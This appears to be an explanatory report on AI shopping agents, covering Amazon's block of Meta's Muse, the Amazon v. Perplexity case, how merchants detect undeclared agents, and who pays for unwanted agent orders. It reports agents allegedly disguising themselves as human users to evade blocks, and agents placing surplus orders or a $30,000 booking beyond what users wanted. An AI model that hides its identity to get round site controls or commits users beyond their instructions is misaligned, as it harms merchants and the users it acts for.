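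Neither company can easily tell whether a person has reviewed an order, because an agent's click on an ordinary checkout page looks the same with or without the user's approval. It's also not entirely clear from the rules how much review is enough. The office manager's approval of a complete list before any payment seems to satisfy both companies' rules, but a standing permission to buy tea at 5 pm probably doesn't.

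A vendor can avoid some of this doubt by making an arrangement with a particular agent provider. Shopify reportedly has a separate checkout for Meta's Muse. Meta says Muse asks for approval of each purchase, which would comply with Shopify's rule if Muse does so reliably.

### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon refuses outside agents that it hasn't authorised, even when a person reviews the purchase. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), it began blocking Meta's agent Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had accepted as Amazon customers.

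Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. It also complained that Muse collected account data and showed people products without regard to their shopping history. Meta had said at the launch that Muse keeps login and payment details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. This addresses part of the security complaint, but Amazon has to rely on Meta's description of how the storage works.

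Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is reasonable as far as consent goes, because a restaurant can agree with a delivery app on fees, opening hours and what happens to a cancelled order, but it can't agree on anything with an agent it doesn't know about. Amazon follows this consent-based approach with its own food-ordering interface for Alexa+.

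Many other merchants turn away agents that identify themselves, perhaps unintentionally. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tried to open the home pages of 555 merchant sites with two programs that declared they were automated. Neither program could read the page at 105 sites, or 18.9%. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail and 43% for the 35 travel sites. The merchants came from two payment processors' public client lists, so these results may not hold for merchants in general. The figures also don't show how many sites refused agents on purpose.

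If a site blocks every agent that identifies itself, developers can get more orders through by hiding what their agents are. The site then loses the information it needs to apply a reasonable limit. A site that wants agents to identify themselves should give them an advantage for doing so, such as faster checkout or access to its order records.

### How well vendors can detect undeclared agents

When an agent doesn't identify itself, the vendor has to detect it from its behaviour, such as how it moves through the site. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues review studies showing that browsing agents can behave measurably differently from people. They also report that challenges, the puzzles and checks meant to keep programs out, don't reliably stop agents. A vendor can therefore expect to catch many agents but can't count on catching all of them, especially as developers change their software.

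Even a good detector can wrongly flag many people if most visitors are human. Suppose a site has 10,000 visitors, 500 of them agents, and its detector flags 90% of the agents and 2% of the people. It flags 450 agents and 190 people, so about 30% of the flagged visitors are human, and it misses the other 50 agents.

If the site blocks everyone the detector flags, it loses the 190 people and any genuine customers who sent the 450 agents. Asking flagged visitors to confirm the order by text message or pay a small deposit would do less harm.

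### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has also gone to court over an agent that its customers chose to use. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account, look at products and buy them. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's AI products in its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

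In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet browser as a human user to get around technical barriers.

Perplexity mainly argues that people should be free to choose which AI they use. If someone may buy a lamp through their own account, Perplexity sees no reason why they shouldn't use software to do it. Amazon replies that the software needs Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. It draws a comparison with delivery apps, since a diner can't sign a restaurant up for a delivery service.

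Amazon argued that Comet failed to disclose when an agent was shopping and sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Perplexity answered that the law targets something like breaking and entering, and that Amazon wanted to stretch it much further. Both may have a point. An agent with access to a shopping account can expose private data or make costly mistakes, but that doesn't make everyone who uses one a party to hacking.

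Perplexity also argued on appeal that Amazon was trying to promote its own AI tools and show users more advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). An agent that goes straight to the requested product threatens advertising income, so Amazon has a commercial reason to keep agents out whatever the security risk. Perplexity has a commercial reason to want them let in too, because Comet is more useful to its users if it works at the largest shops.

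On 9 March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to Courthouse News' *Perplexity AI asks Ninth Circuit to allow shopping tool on Amazon*. She rejected Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond. The appeals court soon suspended the injunction while it considered the case, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*.

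On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the injunction. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court reasoned that the anti-hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

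The ruling is narrow. The judges said they were not setting general rules for AI agents, and they didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

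Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that on 1 December a federal judge dismissed part of the complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

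An agent's technical design could therefore affect its legal position. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the August ruling may make the anti-hacking law less useful to websites when the user's own browser contacts them. If the developer's servers contact the site, a court might decide differently. Eric Goldman, who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. By his account, RMG also routed the brokers' purchase requests through its own internet addresses to help them avoid blocks. He suggests courts may look closely at how much a provider does to help its users.

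Goldman also asks what happens to users if the law treats them as the ones accessing the site. Amazon might bring claims against its own customers, but these would be unpopular and rarely recover much. For a restaurant with one unwanted $60 lunch, suing anyone makes no sense. The case so far concerns whether agents may enter a site at all, and a victory for either company would not solve vendors' problem with unwanted orders.

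### Deposits, caps and slower acceptance

Some safeguards work without identifying the agent, because they apply to every customer. A deposit is the most direct defence against spare table bookings. If a restaurant charges $10 a person, refundable until the day before, an agent that books three tables for six ties up $180 of the user's money. The user loses $120 if the agent fails to cancel two of them in time. The deposit also turns a free booking into a payment, so the user's spending cap and payment mandates apply to it.

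Deposits can put off genuine guests, as other restaurant owners warned Moya. If he has 40 booked seats and a fifth of the guests don't come, he serves 32, so a deposit that ended no-shows would leave him better off as long as bookings stayed above 32. On a Saturday when he is already turning people away, he could lose some bookings without losing any sales. The same deposit might drive away customers he needs on a quiet Tuesday, so it makes sense to charge only at busy times or for large groups.

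A purchase cap limits the damage from one bad order. A restaurant could accept up to 20 meals online and ask for a phone call and payment in advance for anything larger. This would stop an order for twelve hundred portions of rice, but the forty lunches from the misread request would all pass if each was for four people. A limit of one booking per phone number each evening prevents bookings at several restaurants only if the platform applies it across restaurants.

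Shops also need a limit on combined orders from all customers. Without one, the tea shop in the earlier example takes eight hours to clear its backlog after a rush of 300 orders. If it refuses new orders whenever 60 drinks are waiting, it accepts 120 in the first hour and refuses 180. The backlog of 60 drinks then takes two hours to clear, and nobody waits more than an hour. The refused customers find out immediately. But their agents may all try the next shop, so that shop needs a limit as well.

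Accepting orders more slowly gives users time to notice a mistake. A restaurant could wait five minutes before it accepts an unusually large order, and let the customer cancel for free until then. The delay does almost no harm to a lunch ordered at 10:30 and due at 12:15, but it would annoy someone who wants a meal straight away. The restaurant should also reply at once that it has received the order but not yet accepted it, or the agent may buy another lunch elsewhere.

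A vendor can prevent another kind of unwanted order by publishing its full price. If a shop adds tax or delivery charges only at the last step, an agent with a fixed budget may choose something the user wouldn't have approved. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues assessed 330 merchants with online stores and could determine the full price at only 18 of them, though this may be partly because their program couldn't read enough of many sites.

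Booking platforms can act on patterns that a single restaurant can't see. Resy, which blocks fraudulent bookings and overactive accounts, has reported a 50% fall in no-shows by bots. The figure is encouraging, but it comes from a company that sells its service to restaurants, and it could refer to either the number or the rate of no-shows. Bots and brokers had failed to show up at four times the rate of general users, so if their rate halved, it would still be twice that of general users. If Resy instead blocked half of the bots' bookings, the number of no-shows could halve while the remaining bookings stayed as unreliable as before.

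On the telephone, a restaurant has no signature or click pattern to check. It can ask a caller for a number and ring back before it holds a table, which takes staff time but exposes false numbers. Google also lets businesses opt out of its automated calls, but an opt-out covers only one provider, so a restaurant that receives calls from ten would have to opt out of each. The restaurant also can't check whether a company has complied unless it knows which company runs the caller.

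## Who pays for orders the user did not want

If a surplus order gets past all of these safeguards, someone has to pay for it. Suppose a father who wants one delivery tells his agent, "Arrange lunch for the family on Saturday". The agent orders from twelve restaurants at $60 each. Every restaurant accepts, and the agent pays the $720 with his saved card. He wants $660 back for the eleven extra orders.

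### Whether the orders bind him

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, in the wording of the Texas version (Public.Law, *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 322.014*). The same section covers a program that orders from a person, such as a waiter who answers the phone. The father therefore can't escape the contracts just because he never saw them.

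The user could argue that the orders weren't his. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the Act's drafters counted the acts of a person's software as the person's own. They saw a program as a tool whose user should generally answer for the results. But they had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, and they expected courts might treat autonomous programs differently. An agent that turns "lunch" into twelve orders is arguably autonomous in this sense.

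Even then, a court could treat the agent like a human assistant. If an assistant who regularly ordered for a family bought twelve lunches, the restaurants could usually insist on payment, because they had no reason to doubt the assistant's authority. A provider's terms may state that its software is neither the user's agent nor the provider's. According to Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services*, which discusses travel bookings, such a statement is relevant but may not settle the matter. The software's design, the authority the user gave it and the confirmation process may also count.

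The United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has legal force only in countries that enact it, but it addresses unexpected actions by automated systems more directly than UETA does. Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Under article 8, the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

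The father fails the second condition because each of the twelve restaurants received only one order and had no reason to suspect anything wrong. If the agent had sent all twelve orders to one restaurant within a minute, that restaurant should have suspected a mistake. Fan-out makes the mistake more expensive and weakens his best defence.

### Whether he can undo the mistake

Section 10 of UETA, which West Virginia has enacted as *Effect of change or error*, lets an individual avoid the effect of an error he made while dealing with another party's program, if the program gave him no chance to prevent or correct it. He must report the error promptly, return or destroy the goods as the seller reasonably asks, and not have benefited from them. This would help someone who typed 12 instead of 1 on a restaurant's website with no confirmation page. It doesn't fit the father, because his own agent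 made the error and the drafters limited the rule to errors by individuals.

The user might reply that the agent is the provider's program, and that he made the error himself by giving it an unclear instruction. At best, that would help him in a dispute with the provider, but the restaurants would still have valid orders.

Another rule in section 10 fits better. If a buyer and seller agreed on a security procedure that would have caught a change to an order, and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the changed order. In the drafters' example, a buyer orders 100 items, but the buyer's own system changes the number to 1,000. Suppose a delivery platform had agreed to text the father before accepting a third order in one day, and didn't. He could cancel from the third order on, provided he had done his own part. Platforms could adopt such a procedure now, and a signed mandate could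 help prove what he had authorised. Without an agreed procedure, section 10 leaves him to rely on the general law of mistake.

To get out of a contract in the United States, a person who made the mistake alone generally has to show that the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An unwanted $60 lunch ordered at the menu price meets none of these tests.

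In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal applied the law of mistake to contracts that programs had made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its own pricing program from market data, and most of the offers on the exchange disappeared. Quoine's software then closed the positions of some customers who had borrowed to trade, which forced them to buy ether at whatever price was available. B2C2's program was offering ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate, because its programmer had set that fallback price for times when the program lacked data. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

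Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the majority asked what the programmer had known or believed between writing B2C2's program and the trades. He hadn't known that anyone would trade at that price by mistake, and hadn't set out to exploit such a mistake. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of a trade. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by reversing the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have allowed the reversal, because any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

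The father would probably lose under both approaches. He was mistaken about how many orders his agent would place, but each order's terms were correct, and none looked absurd in the way a price 250 times too high does. The ruling isn't binding outside Singapore, and it concerned programs that always give the same output for the same input. A language model may give different outputs, so asking what its programmer expected is less useful. But the restaurants' side of the sale still runs on ordinary software, and nobody there knew of a mistake.

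### Withdrawal rights and food already made

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, consumers can cancel many online purchases without giving a reason, generally within 14 days. If an agent in France bought forty packaged presents when its user wanted four, the user could send 36 back but might have to pay the postage.

Lunch is different because Article 16 excludes goods liable to deteriorate or expire rapidly, and goods made to the customer's specifications. It also excludes catering and leisure services for a specific date, which would cover many prepaid restaurant bookings. Only consumers have the right to withdraw, so the office manager, who buys for her employer, couldn't use it even for packaged goods. British law has very similar rules. The United States has no general right to withdraw from an online purchase.

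A European user could also argue that he never acknowledged a duty to pay. Article 8 of the EU Consumer Rights Directive requires a website to label its final button with words such as "order with obligation to pay", so that the consumer explicitly acknowledges that duty. If the site doesn't, the order doesn't bind the consumer. When an agent presses a properly labelled button, it's unclear whether the consumer has acknowledged the duty. A court could treat the agent's click as the consumer's, as American law probably would.

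If the contracts stand, the father pays for the cooked food. American sales law lets a seller claim the full price of goods it can't resell with reasonable effort, such as a finished lunch. If he cancels before a kitchen has started, the restaurant loses roughly its profit and overheads on the meal. If ingredients and packaging cost $25 of each $60 order, cancelling all eleven in time would cut what he might owe from $660 to $385, and many restaurants would ask for nothing. But he has already paid, so he has to ask for a refund.

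### An unauthorised payment and a wrong purchase

Payment law protects people far better against unauthorised card use than against a wrong purchase made by them or someone they trusted. US law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The father gave his agent the card to buy things. Geoffrey Fowler had also given Operator access to his grocery accounts, and he received the eggs it ordered.

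| What happened | How a US card issuer would probably treat it | What the cardholder can recover |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card number | Unauthorised use | All but $50 at most |
| The restaurant charges twice for one order | Billing error | The second charge |
| The lunch never arrives | Billing error | The price |
| The agent orders eleven lunches too many | Authorised | Nothing, unless the issuer has a special scheme |
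| The user approves the wrong dish | Authorised | Nothing |

The customer may have to pay for a duplicate order. If an agent retries after a timeout and the restaurant cooks two lunches, the card statement shows the same amount twice, but the restaurant filled both orders and can justify both charges. To dispute a billing error on a credit card, the customer has to write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge.

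The rule is even clearer for debit cards and bank transfers, which Regulation E governs in the United States. According to its official interpretation, a customer who gives someone access to an account is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rule was written for relatives and colleagues, and software isn't a person, but a bank could argue that the company running the agent is one. Someone whose agent is out of control therefore has reason to call the bank as well as the restaurants.

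British law is also unsettled. The law firm Pinsent Masons finds it unclear whether the consumer, the developer or someone else is liable when an agent's payment goes wrong. It notes that the rules for checking a payer's identity assume that a person starts each payment. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in March that it would consider whether agent payments need new rules (Payment Expert (2026)). It has since asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities doing so could create, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

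One possible model is Britain's scheme for refunding people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer. The sending and receiving payment firms split the refund equally, up to £85,000 in total. Freshfields (2026) warns that a similar rule for agents could expose payment firms to large losses, because agents can authorise many payments quickly. It suggests that payment firms and agent developers agree in advance how to share the risk. The scheme currently covers only fraud, so it would not cover an agent that orders too much by mistake.

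### American Express's protection against agent error

American Express announced on 14 April 2026 that it would cover mistaken purchases by registered agents, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company called this an industry first. It worded the announcement as a promise for the future, and said that full terms would follow. The conditions it published in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* were these:

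- The customer must pay with a US credit card issued by American Express itself.
- The agent must be registered with the company and use its developer kit.
- The agent must have sent American Express a record of what the customer approved, which the company calls the authenticated purchase intent.
- The purchase must differ from that record.
- The customer must first have tried to return the goods, where a return is possible.

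An eligible customer gets back the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. American Express may reject a claim if it is fraudulent or if the approved request is too subjective to check, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It can also change the terms or suspend or limit agent purchases at any time.

Whether the father would get his $660 back depends on how his request was recorded. If the record reads "one lunch from one restaurant, at most $60", eleven of the orders clearly differ from it. If it reads "arrange a really nice lunch", he may get nothing. And if the agent misread his request and wrote "twelve lunches", and he approved that without looking, the protection doesn't apply because the purchases match the record. The scheme is most useful to people who state exact limits, and their agents are also the easiest to stop before they buy.

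American Express also has to know what the agent bought, because a $60 payment to a restaurant could be for the right lunch or the wrong one. In April it was still developing the part of its system that receives the contents of a cart. The published conditions leave open whether American Express pays for the refund itself or takes the money back from the restaurant, which a restaurant owner would want to know before supporting the scheme.

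### The $30,000 speaking slot

Some commitments cause trouble before the user has paid anything. Sebastian Heyneman, who founded a technology company in San Francisco, told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, which cites The New York Times. The agent ran on Tasklet, a service that automates business tasks. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, said such problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions.

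CBS News doesn't report whether Heyneman paid, withdrew or negotiated a lower fee, so we can't tell from this case who bears such a loss. His legal position would have depended on what the agent wrote. If the agent had only obtained an offer, he could have declined without paying anything. If it had accepted in his name, the organiser could have argued that he had let the agent negotiate for him and that the organiser had relied on the acceptance.

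Card rules and American Express's protection would have done little for him at that stage because there was no charge to dispute. A rule that held acceptances for his approval would have stopped this one, but a cap on card spending would not have.

### What UK regulators expect of businesses

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, told businesses in March that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. The CMA can fine businesses that break consumer law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) is mainly about businesses that use agents to deal with customers. It covers a shop whose refund agent ignores people's rights, as well as a company that offers consumers an agent as a service. It doesn't settle whether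 consumers must pay for what their own agents ordered.

The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October by the CMA, the FCA and two other regulators, sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators want businesses to think about who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right. Providers therefore know which questions to answer, but contracts and the courts will largely decide how the loss is divided.

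The law limits what contracts with consumers can do, though. The CMA said in LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* that Meta changed its terms to make them fairer after talks with the regulator, before launching Muse in Britain in November. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that sells a service to a consumer must perform it with reasonable care and skill, and it can't exclude that duty in its terms. A claim against the provider on this basis looks more promising for a British father than one against twelve restaurants. He would have to show that a careful provider would have prevented the eleven extra orders, and it is uncertain how a court would judge that for a language model.

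### Laws against automated buying and booking

The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, bans bypassing the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or the order in which people buy. It also bans selling tickets obtained that way if the seller took part in the bypassing or should have known about it. The act covers public events, such as concerts and sports matches, at venues that hold more than 200 people.

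The Act applies to personal buyers as well as professional resellers. If a personal agent bypasses a control to buy six seats where the limit is four, its user or provider could be liable even if the user's family uses all six. An agent that buys two seats without bypassing any control doesn't violate the Act, no matter how fast it is. The Act doesn't cover lunch orders or restaurant reservations.

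New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, signed in December 2024, bars online reservation services from listing, advertising or selling tables without the restaurant's written agreement. The law is aimed at brokers, so it probably didn't cover the investor whose agent flooded Resy with requests, since he wanted to eat at the restaurant himself. An agent provider that advertised tables at named restaurants, or charged for each table, would be much closer to what the law forbids.

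Neither law would do much about an agent that books three tables and fails to cancel two, because the agent hasn't sold anything or bypassed any controls. Neither law requires anyone to compensate the restaurants, either.

### Who should bear the loss

The case for charging the user is that he chose the agent, gave it a card and wrote the instruction. The restaurants did what he appeared to ask. If users could hand back every order they regretted, they would have less reason to set limits or read confirmations. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) passes on advice from two British regulators that people should check when an agent needs their approval and can start with its most limited mode. This advice is sensible, but the father couldn't have predicted twelve orders from a request for lunch, and the agent could have placed them all before he picked up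 his phone.

The provider is in the best position to stop the extra orders, and it can also spread their cost across all instructions. If one instruction in 10,000 led to a $660 loss, 6.6 cents per instruction would cover it. Providers also have a commercial reason to pay. In a survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake.

Providers can fairly object that some claims would come from people who had changed their minds. Morgan Lewis expects them to resist paying when the customer gave wrong information or approved an accurate confirmation without reading it. UK Finance (2025), the British banking trade body, points out that responsibility is harder to trace when several agents are involved, because an error in one can spread to the others. Someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer may have no provider to claim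 from.

The case for charging vendors is weakest for a single restaurant. It could phone every customer before cooking, but staff would spend time confirming every genuine order to catch a rare mistake, and the customer's agent might answer the phone. The case is stronger against a delivery platform that receives all twelve orders from one account and doesn't ask the user about them.

It is probably fairest to pay the restaurants first and divide the cost afterwards. The provider would refund the user for any order that went beyond what he had approved, and the user would pay for orders that matched a clear and accurate confirmation. A platform that ignored an obvious pattern would share the provider's bill. Nobody showed the father twelve orders, so the provider and perhaps the platform would owe him $660. This gives providers a strong reason to keep good records of approvals, because without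 a record they would always pay.

When an agent books a restaurant table without a deposit or card details and nobody shows up, the restaurant usually bears the loss. It took no payment that could be refunded or kept, so it would have to claim its lost sales from the customer, and the sum rarely justifies the effort.
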